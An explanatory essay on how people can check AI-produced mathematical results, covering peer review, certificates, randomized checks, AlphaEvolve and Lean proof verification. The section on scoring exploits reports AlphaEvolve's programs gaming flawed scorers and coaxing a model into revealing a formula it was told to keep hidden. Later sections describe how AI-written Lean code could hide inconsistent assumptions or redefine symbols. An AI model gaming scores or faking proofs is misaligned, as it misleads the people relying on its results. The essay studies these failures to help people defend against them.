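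In the talk *All About the CFSG*, Solomon (2017) quoted a referee who feared that the classification of finite simple groups would soon be a result "that no one understands the proof of". Solomon pointed out that understanding a proof is less demanding than checking every line. He and Lyons were still finding small gaps in the proof.

Writing a second proof also gets harder as people make more use of the first. Solomon describes a statement that would help with one of the remaining cases and follows from a known theorem. But the proof of that theorem relies on the classification, so using it would be circular. Mathematicians have been proving results this way for forty years, so the authors have to check which of the results they use depend on the classification.

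A formal proof would remove much of the dependence on memory. One early part of the classification, Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 theorem, already has one.

### What ordinary reviewers catch

Most papers get far less scrutiny than twelve referees over four years. To test ordinary peer review, Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) and Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted errors in medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. In both studies the typical reviewer missed most of the errors. Schroter's team also found that a short training course helped only slightly.

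Several reviewers may catch more errors than one, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. The studies also can't show how often real papers contain errors like these. For mathematics, *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, includes an estimate by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that about a third of published, refereed papers contain significant errors, meaning incorrect proofs or theorems that their authors believed. Lamport gives this estimate while arguing for his own method of writing proofs, so it deserves some caution, but the true figure is unlikely to be close to zero.

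Reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed often enough that the acceptance of many papers depended partly on which committee read them. This is less worrying than missed errors, because reviewers can reasonably differ over how interesting a paper is. But it means readers can infer less about a paper's quality from its acceptance than they might hope.

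Peer review sometimes catches serious errors. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause in 1993, and that a reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. The theorem was famous and its reviewers were presumably highly motivated, but reviewers of ordinary papers may be less so.

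### Reading 17 million lines

At ten seconds a line, a reader gets through 2,880 lines in an eight-hour day and 720,000 in a year of 250 working days. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the exact length of the Riemann proof as 17,374,215 lines, which would take 24.1 years to read at that rate. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the figure of 250,000 pages that has also circulated was a joke, for which Alpöge has apologised.

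The same calculation works for other formal texts. The line counts below for Kepler, Mathlib and Fermat come from Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). The Stacks Project is an open reference work in algebra and geometry that AI agents have translated into Lean. Its line count comes from UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

| Formal text | Lines | Time for one reader |
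|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 | 8 months |
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 3.5 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 18 years |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | 22 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | 24 years |

Ten seconds a line is only a guess, and it allows time for reading but not much thought. But there is also less mathematics than the line counts suggest. The Stacks Project has about 7,654 pages in ordinary language, so each page became roughly 2,100 lines of Lean, which would take almost six hours to read. Machine-written code can also be longer than necessary. Hales mentions a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that pruning cut from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. A good ordinary-language version of the Riemann proof would be much less work to check, though still a lot.

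The biggest change is in the speed of writing compared with reading. The Flyspeck team produced half a million lines in 20 work-years, or about 100 lines per person per working day. One person reading at ten seconds a line could keep up with nearly 29 such writers. Claude agents wrote the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at almost 1.2 million lines a day, and keeping up with them would take about 410 full-time readers. Jared Lichtman, who has launched a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. At the same reading speed, one person would need 1.4 million working years to read them.

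Hiring more readers would reduce the delay, and about 5,900 people could read the Riemann proof in a day. But each would see only 2,880 lines, and none of them would know whether the pieces fit together. Mathematicians already accept this on a smaller scale. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands their own part and nobody understands the whole. The kernel checks that the parts of a formal proof fit together, but a person has to check this in an ordinary-language proof.

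### Whether errors surface in the end

Many mathematicians would reply that refereeing is only the first check. Other people will use a result that matters, and if it is wrong, they will eventually run into trouble. For example, Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture around 1990, and in 1994 Hales, who was working on the same problem, published counterexamples to parts of the argument. The classification of finite simple groups has held up well in use. In 2004, Aschbacher wrote that mathematicians had solved virtually all the major problems in finite group theory that were open before 1980.

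But using a theorem mainly tests whether its statement is true, not whether its proof is complete. If the statement is true, using it will never lead to a contradiction, even if the proof has a gap. This is why mathematicians learned so little about the quasithin gap from the success of the classification. They found the gaps by going back to the proof, which people who only cite a theorem have no reason to do.

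Errors can survive even when people do study the proof. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem that a certain kind of function on the complex plane has at most one maximal region that the function maps onto itself and that no outside point maps into. One step of the proof took two separate regions without holes and claimed that the points mapping into at least one of them must form a disconnected set. This claim fails for a function as simple as e^z + z, but nobody noticed the error for about half a century.

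Bayer and colleagues report that some later papers had relied on Baker's theorem. Different methods can rescue some of those papers' main results, but others are open questions again. Several mathematicians had found Baker's method so useful that they adapted and generalised it, which spread the flaw instead of exposing it. Nobody yet knows whether his theorem is true.

Eventual correction also does little to help someone who has to decide now. In the nineteenth century, two proofs of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, each stood for eleven years before mathematicians found the mistakes. A person who relied on either proof in the meantime had no way to tell that it was wrong.

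The reply also assumes that there are enough interested readers for all the papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists write considerably more papers once they start using language models, and AI companies have begun to release results in bulk. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three of them the next day, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI says that 300 of the remaining 719 main results have formal proofs in Lean, which leaves 419 without one. If two referees each spent a week on every one of those, the reviews would take almost 17 working years in total.

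Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects to asking researchers to do this work unpaid, especially when the proofs may not have been written for human readers. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician says of science in general that people can now generate thousands of theories for a given problem, and that the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. If most of those theories go unused, nobody will discover their mistakes by using them.

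## Choosing a form of result that can be checked

OpenAI's 419 manuscripts without formal proofs would take years to referee because someone has to read each one line by line. People who set an AI system a hard problem can avoid some of this work by deciding beforehand what kind of result the system must produce. Cole, for example, presented two factors rather than his worksheets.

The table lists the main forms of result, starting with those that usually take people the least effort to check.

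| Form of result | How to check it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit object, such as a factor or a counterexample | Test the object against the definition | Whether the definition is right |
| Program with a score | Run the program and compute the score | Whether the score measures what they want |
| Log of an exhaustive search | Replay every step by machine | Whether the search covered the whole problem |
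| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem in the code is the one claimed |
| Prediction | Make the measurement | Whether success in one case carries over to others |

The order is only rough, since a computer can take much longer to check the log of a big search than it took to check the Riemann proof. Logs still come before formal proofs here because a search usually starts from a short list of simple conditions, while a theorem can rest on layers of definitions that someone has to read.

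### Why "there is none" is harder to certify

People can't always choose the form that is easiest to check, because some claims can't be proved by showing an object. Suppose someone wants to colour a map of 1,000 countries with three colours so that neighbours always differ. If such a colouring exists, anyone can check it by looking at each border once. If none exists, there is no comparable object to check, and nobody can go through every way of colouring the map, because the number of ways has 478 digits.

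Computer scientists use *NP* for the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and *co-NP* for the class for which every "no" has one. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

Whether a map has a three-colouring is a question in NP. Most researchers think it isn't in co-NP, but nobody has proved this. The question is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that a computer can quickly translate any other NP question into it. If every map without a three-colouring had a short certificate, every "no" answer to an NP question would have one too, and NP and co-NP would be the same class.

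Both definitions require a certificate in every case, so a particular "no" may still be easy to certify. For example, Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so a map of Europe needs more than three colours. Factoring, which asks whether a number has a factor below some limit, is in both classes. Such a factor certifies a "yes", and a full list of the number's prime factors, with evidence that each is prime, certifies a "no". Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that this evidence can always be short.

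The kissing number problem in geometry shows how different the two kinds of claim can be. The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, it is six. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found an arrangement of 593 balls in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check it by computing the distance between the balls in each of the 175,528 pairs. The best proven upper limit is 868, and lowering it requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement. The researchers had no way to get strong upper limits from AlphaEvolve.

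Some theorems let researchers prove that one kind of object doesn't exist by finding an object of another kind. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found conditions under which a single function proves that no packing of equal balls in a given dimension can exceed a certain density. A checker then has to examine one function instead of every packing. In dimensions 8 and 24, the best such function gives the exact maximum density, but mathematicians don't expect this in most other dimensions. It's worth looking for a theorem like this before asking an AI system to show that something doesn't exist.

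### Logs of exhaustive searches

A failed search is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2, whatever d is. It reached 200 terms without help and 380 with a hint. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa established this limit in 2014 with an exhaustive search whose log took up 13 gigabytes.

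Mathematicians had been using computers to rule out cases for decades by then. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface. To prove it in 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand patterns of neighbouring countries. A computer confirmed that each pattern could be replaced with something smaller, and that a four-colouring of the resulting smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The supposed map therefore can't exist.

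The computer's part of the proof of the four color theorem took more than a thousand hours, too much for anyone to repeat by hand, and philosophers argued over whether the result was a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal version of the proof in the proof assistant Coq. He proved that the case-checking program does what the argument needs, so readers no longer have to take that program on trust.

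The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is an even more extreme example. The problem is to determine whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 fits in less than a kilobyte, and a checker has to look at fewer than 10,000 triples. The proof that no colouring reaches 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, about two hundred billion times as much.

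They found that proof with a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of simple conditions. The conditions were that 3, 4 and 5 are not all red and not all blue, and likewise for every other triple. The solver guesses some colours and works out which others they force. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver adds a condition that rules out every colouring containing that combination of guesses. Ruling out many colourings at once let 800 processor cores finish in about two days, although the number of colourings has 2,356 digits.

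The log lists the new conditions in order. For each one, a checker assumes that the condition fails and follows the forced colours until they contradict an earlier condition. The last entry is a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guesses. A bug in the solver can't make a correct checker accept a false result, because the checker relies only on the original conditions and on steps it has already confirmed. But the checker has to go through the whole log, so checking saves much less work than it did with Cole's factors.

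### Checking with random questions

A checker that is allowed a tiny chance of error can sometimes avoid going through everything. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977 involving *matrices*, here square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. To get one entry of the product AB of two matrices, you multiply a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and add up the results. Each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, so the whole product takes n³.

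Suppose an AI system claims that AB equals a matrix C. Freivalds's test has three steps:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two answers.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n². If C is correct, the two answers always agree.

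For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the system reports 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), which exposes the mistake. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43) and the mistake goes undetected. Of the four possible lists, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose it.

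The same argument works for any wrong C. The difference AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The product of row i and r is s if the jth coin toss gave 0 and s + d if it gave 1, where s depends only on the other tosses. These can't both be zero, so at least one outcome of that toss exposes the mistake. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most one half, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

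For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. Recalculating entries one at a time with the same 6 billion multiplications would cover only 0.6% of them and would probably miss a single wrong entry. The Kepler referees' partial check had the same weakness. Freivalds's test does better because every round mixes together all the entries of C. But the checker must toss the coins after the system has fixed its answer, since a system with access to r in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

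*Interactive proofs*, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, extend this idea to a conversation. Suppose someone claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A sceptic secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the claimant which one it was. If the networks are different, a claimant with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the claimant can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

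If a proposed solution to a problem would be quick to check, a sceptic can also check the claim that no solution exists, even without a short certificate. The sceptic asks random questions and tests the answers, a procedure called an interactive proof. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed around 1990 that every claim of this kind (the class co-NP) has an interactive proof, as do many harder claims. However, the side answering the questions may need an enormous amount of computation. A transcript is also weaker evidence for outsiders, who can't tell whether the questions were random. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge borrow from this work.

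The *PCP theorem* of 1992 (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") removes the need for a conversation. A computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. The rewritten proof is longer, but it spreads any mistake so widely that a few random symbols are likely to reveal it.

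No one can referee an ordinary paper this way, because the rewriting has to start from a formal proof with no steps left out. Even with a formal proof, the method often helps little, since a normal checker can go through the whole proof, as several did with the Riemann proof.

### Programs scored by an automatic test

In many research problems, the goal is to find the best answer anyone can, so a score is more useful than a yes or no. AlphaEvolve is built for these problems. It starts with a few simple programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. A scoring program, which the user normally supplies, runs each new version and scores it, and the highest-scoring versions go into the next round.

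*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the text of a lecture, explains why it can help to search among programs instead of among the objects themselves. The method looks for objects that a short program can describe, and a language model can make small changes to a promising program because it captures roughly which programs are similar. In most of the experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, the programs were search methods with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates.

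The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months, whereas his team, who often weren't experts in the field, needed a day or two. Terence Tao, another member of the team, warned that successes of current AI models are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". The study is unusually useful because it reports its failures too.

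A score covers only the cases that the scoring program tries. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. When researchers gave AlphaEvolve this problem, they scored its programs only on grids where n is a perfect square. It found the best tiling for those grids, but the program they tested on other grids did well on some and badly on others.

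Extending a result from tested cases to all cases requires a proof. The team looked for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite three-dimensional space with p³ points, where p is prime. AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points that worked for every prime of a certain type that they tried. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that covers all primes of this type, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

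### When a search exploits the scoring program

A search that tries thousands of programs will tend to find any scoring mistake that raises the score. This happened on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, which was to find a function whose overlap with slightly shifted copies of itself never gets too small. The scoring program estimated these overlaps numerically, and AlphaEvolve kept finding very irregular functions for which the estimates were far too high. The scores were impossible, since mathematicians had already proved that no function could score above 0.411.

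In another problem, the team wanted to find the smallest share of triangles that a network can have for each share of connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The scoring program plotted them as points on a graph, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass through combinations that no network has. AlphaEvolve placed its points to take advantage of this.

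The researchers noticed the problem because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They replaced the straight lines with a conservative rule based on how fast the true curve can rise, and AlphaEvolve's results then approached the correct answer.

A third loophole came from using a language model in the test. AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function, and they could pay to question a cheap model that had access to it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but the programs eventually phrased questions so that it sometimes repeated the formula. Restricting the model to answering "yes" or "no" closed the loophole, although many of its answers were still wrong.

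The team easily recognised the impossible scores because they already knew a limit. On an open problem, the best proven limit may be far from the best known result, as it is for kissing numbers in eleven dimensions. A small exploit could then look like a small improvement, and AlphaEvolve reported small improvements on 23 problems. So it's important to check the object again without relying on the score. On one problem, the researchers compared a fast scoring program that rounded its numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions.

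Some of their results still need such a check. They searched for *spherical designs*, which are sets of points on a sphere over which certain functions have the same average as over the whole sphere. They accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸ and left it to future work to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby, so these arrangements are strong candidates but not yet certificates.

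An unexpected score can also mean the researchers were wrong. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve ruled out fewer cases than the researchers had expected. When they looked at the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of their conditions. They proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

### Results since AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's output can be useful in ways that its score doesn't measure. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used it to study the permutation group, which describes the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Quanta Magazine reports that they were looking for large values of a quantity called the d-invariant, and that AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code. When the number of cards was a power of 2, the code shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians worked out what those lines did and found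 huge higher-dimensional cubes in a structure that people had studied for 50 years. They would probably have learned much less from a long list of shuffles with the same score.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* names three results that, by July 2026, had provided the first solid evidence that AI systems can make progress on major open problems. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, an expression built from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. A counterexample is an ideal result to ask for because you can check it by calculating the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then showing that the map sends two different points to the same place and so can't have an inverse.

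*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to testing AI systems. Its problems require hard mathematical discoveries, but a program checks every proposed answer. The paper also describes a newer DeepMind system, Aletheia, that has produced several papers with little human help. Producing a paper is more ambitious than producing an object with a score, but papers are much harder to check.

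### Predictions

In the natural sciences, an AI system's result is often a prediction that no calculation can fully confirm. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), a vice president at Google DeepMind, describes the company's AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A public database now holds more than 200 million of its predictions. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody will check every prediction.

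People can check the system's track record. In the CASP competition, organisers ask teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's success there in 2020 is good evidence that its predictions are accurate for similar proteins, and weaker evidence that they are accurate for unusual ones.

The other example is GNoME, which predicted that 380,000 new materials would be stable. As Kohli notes, someone still has to make and test the promising ones. At one material a day, a laboratory would need more than 1,000 years to test all 380,000. But sampling works better here than it does for a proof. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen materials were stable, chemists could expect about 80% of the rest to be stable too, and each failure would waste only one experiment.

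### Theorems with only very long proofs

A formal proof avoids this uncertainty, but nobody can say in advance how long it will have to be. This follows from work that Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A program could then find out whether the statement has a proof by checking every text up to that limit. But no program can do this for every statement in a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. So for any limit that a computer can calculate in this way, there are theorems whose shortest proofs exceed it.

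Gödel's methods can be used to construct a provable statement that has no short proof. Take a system S that proves only true statements, and a statement that amounts to "S has no proof of this statement with fewer than a billion billion symbols". If S had such a proof, the statement would be false, and S would have proved something false. So S has no such proof, and the statement is true. S can still prove it by going through every text below that length and confirming that none is a proof of the statement, but this would take far more than a billion billion symbols.

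The argument in the last paragraph is short because it assumes that S proves only true statements, which S can't prove about itself. In 1936 Gödel announced that, more generally, moving to a stronger system makes some proofs enormously shorter. Someone with an impossibly long proof might therefore get a short one by accepting stronger assumptions, but would then have to trust those assumptions as well.

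None of this shows that a theorem mathematicians care about needs a long proof. The statement about S was made up to prove the point, although Harvey Friedman later found more natural examples about finite trees. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, but it is only the first one that Alpöge and Claude found, and other people may well find a much shorter one. The claim that no such proof exists is another claim that something doesn't exist, and proving it would require ruling out every much shorter proof.

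## Checking a machine-written formal proof

Eight days before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask whenever someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem. He wrote in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that such code is an important signal, but AI-generated code needs some tests first. The questions are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their statement of 21 November around the same questions. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks and published a log of them.

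### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every object has a *type*, or kind. The number 3 has type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a complex number has type ℂ. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object whose type is that statement. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and addition has two rules: n + 0 is n, and n plus the number after m is the number after n + m. To check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel applies the second rule twice and the first rule once. This turns 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is what 4 means, so the kernel accepts the proof.

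Almost nobody writes proofs in the basic language that Lean's kernel checks. People and AI systems write in shorthand, and a much larger part of Lean, the *elaborator*, translates it into that language, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A bug in the elaborator's automatic steps usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects the faulty proof. But the elaborator also translates the statement being proved, and the kernel can't check whether that translation matches what the author meant.

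An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Riemann proof depends on three axioms, all standard in Lean. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing an object from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects equal once they have been grouped together, just as 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

### Reading the statement

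Alpöge didn't write the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that he proved. It was already in Mathlib. The definition opens with `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=`, which only gives the statement a name and doesn't claim that it is true. The rest has five parts, in this order:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
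| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in this list, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

To read the third part correctly, you have to know that ℕ starts at 0 in Lean. Someone who starts counting at 1 would think the list begins at −4. Read that way, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2.

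Buzzard gives an example in which the same convention makes a statement false. The line `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it fails because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement without error but would never accept a proof of it, so people tend to notice this kind of mistake when they try to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean can still accept a proof of it.

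The fourth part of the definition excludes the point 1, where the zeta function goes to infinity and has no value. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib's version has a meaningless value there.

Mathlib treats division similarly, defining any number divided by 0 as 0. This doesn't cause contradictions, because rules such as (x/y) × y = x apply only when y isn't 0, but it can change what a statement means. For example, "Some number x has 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, because 1/0 = 0 there. Division of natural numbers also rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 in ℕ. In the Riemann statement, however, 1/2 is an ordinary fraction, because the real part of s is a real number and Lean gives both sides of the equation the same type.

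The hardest part to check is the term `riemannZeta`, because its definition relies on a lot of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others added the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. They also formalised Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with a faulty definition of the functions involved.

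A reader can also check the definition of `riemannZeta` by looking at what has been proved about it. Mathlib has a proof that `riemannZeta` equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the zeta function, however Mathlib constructs it. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

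The definition of the Riemann hypothesis is short because it builds on years of work by the people who wrote and reviewed Mathlib. Mathlib doesn't yet contain everything needed to state other famous problems so briefly. According to Buzzard, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

He also reports that the AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of them affect the theorem's meaning, including the definitions of most of the 26 exceptional groups. Reading those lines at ten seconds each would take two working days, though checking the definition of an exceptional group would take much longer.

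Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is some evidence, because a list with a group missing would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

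A theorem can become too easy to prove if its assumptions can't all be true. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates this with the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A bad formal version assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number meets both conditions, so there is nothing to check and the kernel accepts a proof. The Riemann statement doesn't have this problem, since mathematicians have known for more than a century that some zeros meet its conditions.

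Such assumptions may not appear in the theorem itself. Rute (2025), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, warned that an AI system could make a proof look believable by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem, where a reader who checks only the last few lines would miss them. He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

Sometimes the formal statement is fine but isn't the problem it is supposed to be. Commelin, Lezeau and Baliuka (2026), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, discussed a website that presented a formal solution to one of Green's open problems. Lezeau pointed out that the solution proved only a trivial upper bound already in the literature. Someone had wrongly labelled the formal statement as open research. Finding this error took a person who knew the problem, because checking the proof again would not have exposed it.

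Some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have a different gap: their Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. By Buzzard's count, about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and around 38 of those have this gap. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard says OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Even so, a reader of a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main result.

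A similar dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of another famous open problem. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's code establishes a weak kind of existence, which doesn't count under the official description of the problem unless the proof also shows that the theory has certain properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the company, but anyone with the background can easily check this objection by comparing the theorem in the code with the official description.

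### Compiling the code

Once people know what the theorem means, they have to compile the code. Lean then processes every file in order and sends each proof to the kernel. The Riemann proof has 175,187 files, or *modules*, averaging 99 lines each. Sutherland compiled all of them without an error. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of other people have too, and that they all obtained the same exported proof.

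This rules out missing files, broken steps and results that depend on something peculiar to the author's computer. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports a stricter test, in which a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced all 61.6 billion bytes of the exported proof.

Checking a large proof takes a powerful computer, so not everyone can do it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

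Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof and only prints a warning. The official Lean manual says that the basic check catches an explicit `sorry`, an unfinished proof and honest bugs in the automatic steps, but assumes that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest too.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* gives seven tiny files that all compile. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. One of the six bad files skips the kernel, and rechecking it with the kernel exposes the problem. Two rely on an extra axiom or a placeholder, which show up when Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem. The other three change the meaning of the symbols and pass every kernel check, including one by a separate program, so the only way to catch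 them is to read the statement and its definitions.

### Matching the theorem to the statement

The last three of those files show why finding a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` in Alpöge's code isn't enough to establish that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for an author to replace the standard definition of the natural numbers. A theorem can then look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something else. Nobody would find such a change in 17 million lines by reading them.

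*Statement matching* means confirming that the theorem proved in code is the theorem that was claimed. The communities did this for the Riemann proof in four steps:

1. They wrote a separate file, the *challenge*, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorems with `sorry` in place of each proof.
2. Lean exported both the challenge and Alpöge's proof as plain data.
3. A comparison program checked that each theorem in the proof has the same statement as in the challenge, with the same definitions behind it.
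4. The program listed the axioms that the proof uses and compared them with a list of permitted ones.

Someone who wants to know what Alpöge proved therefore has to read only the challenge. It contains the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems, including the version for all Dirichlet L-functions. The challenge and everything it depends on come to 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items), compared with 1,468,418 for the whole proof. All 51,692 come from Lean, Mathlib and the challenge file, so none depend on Alpöge's code.

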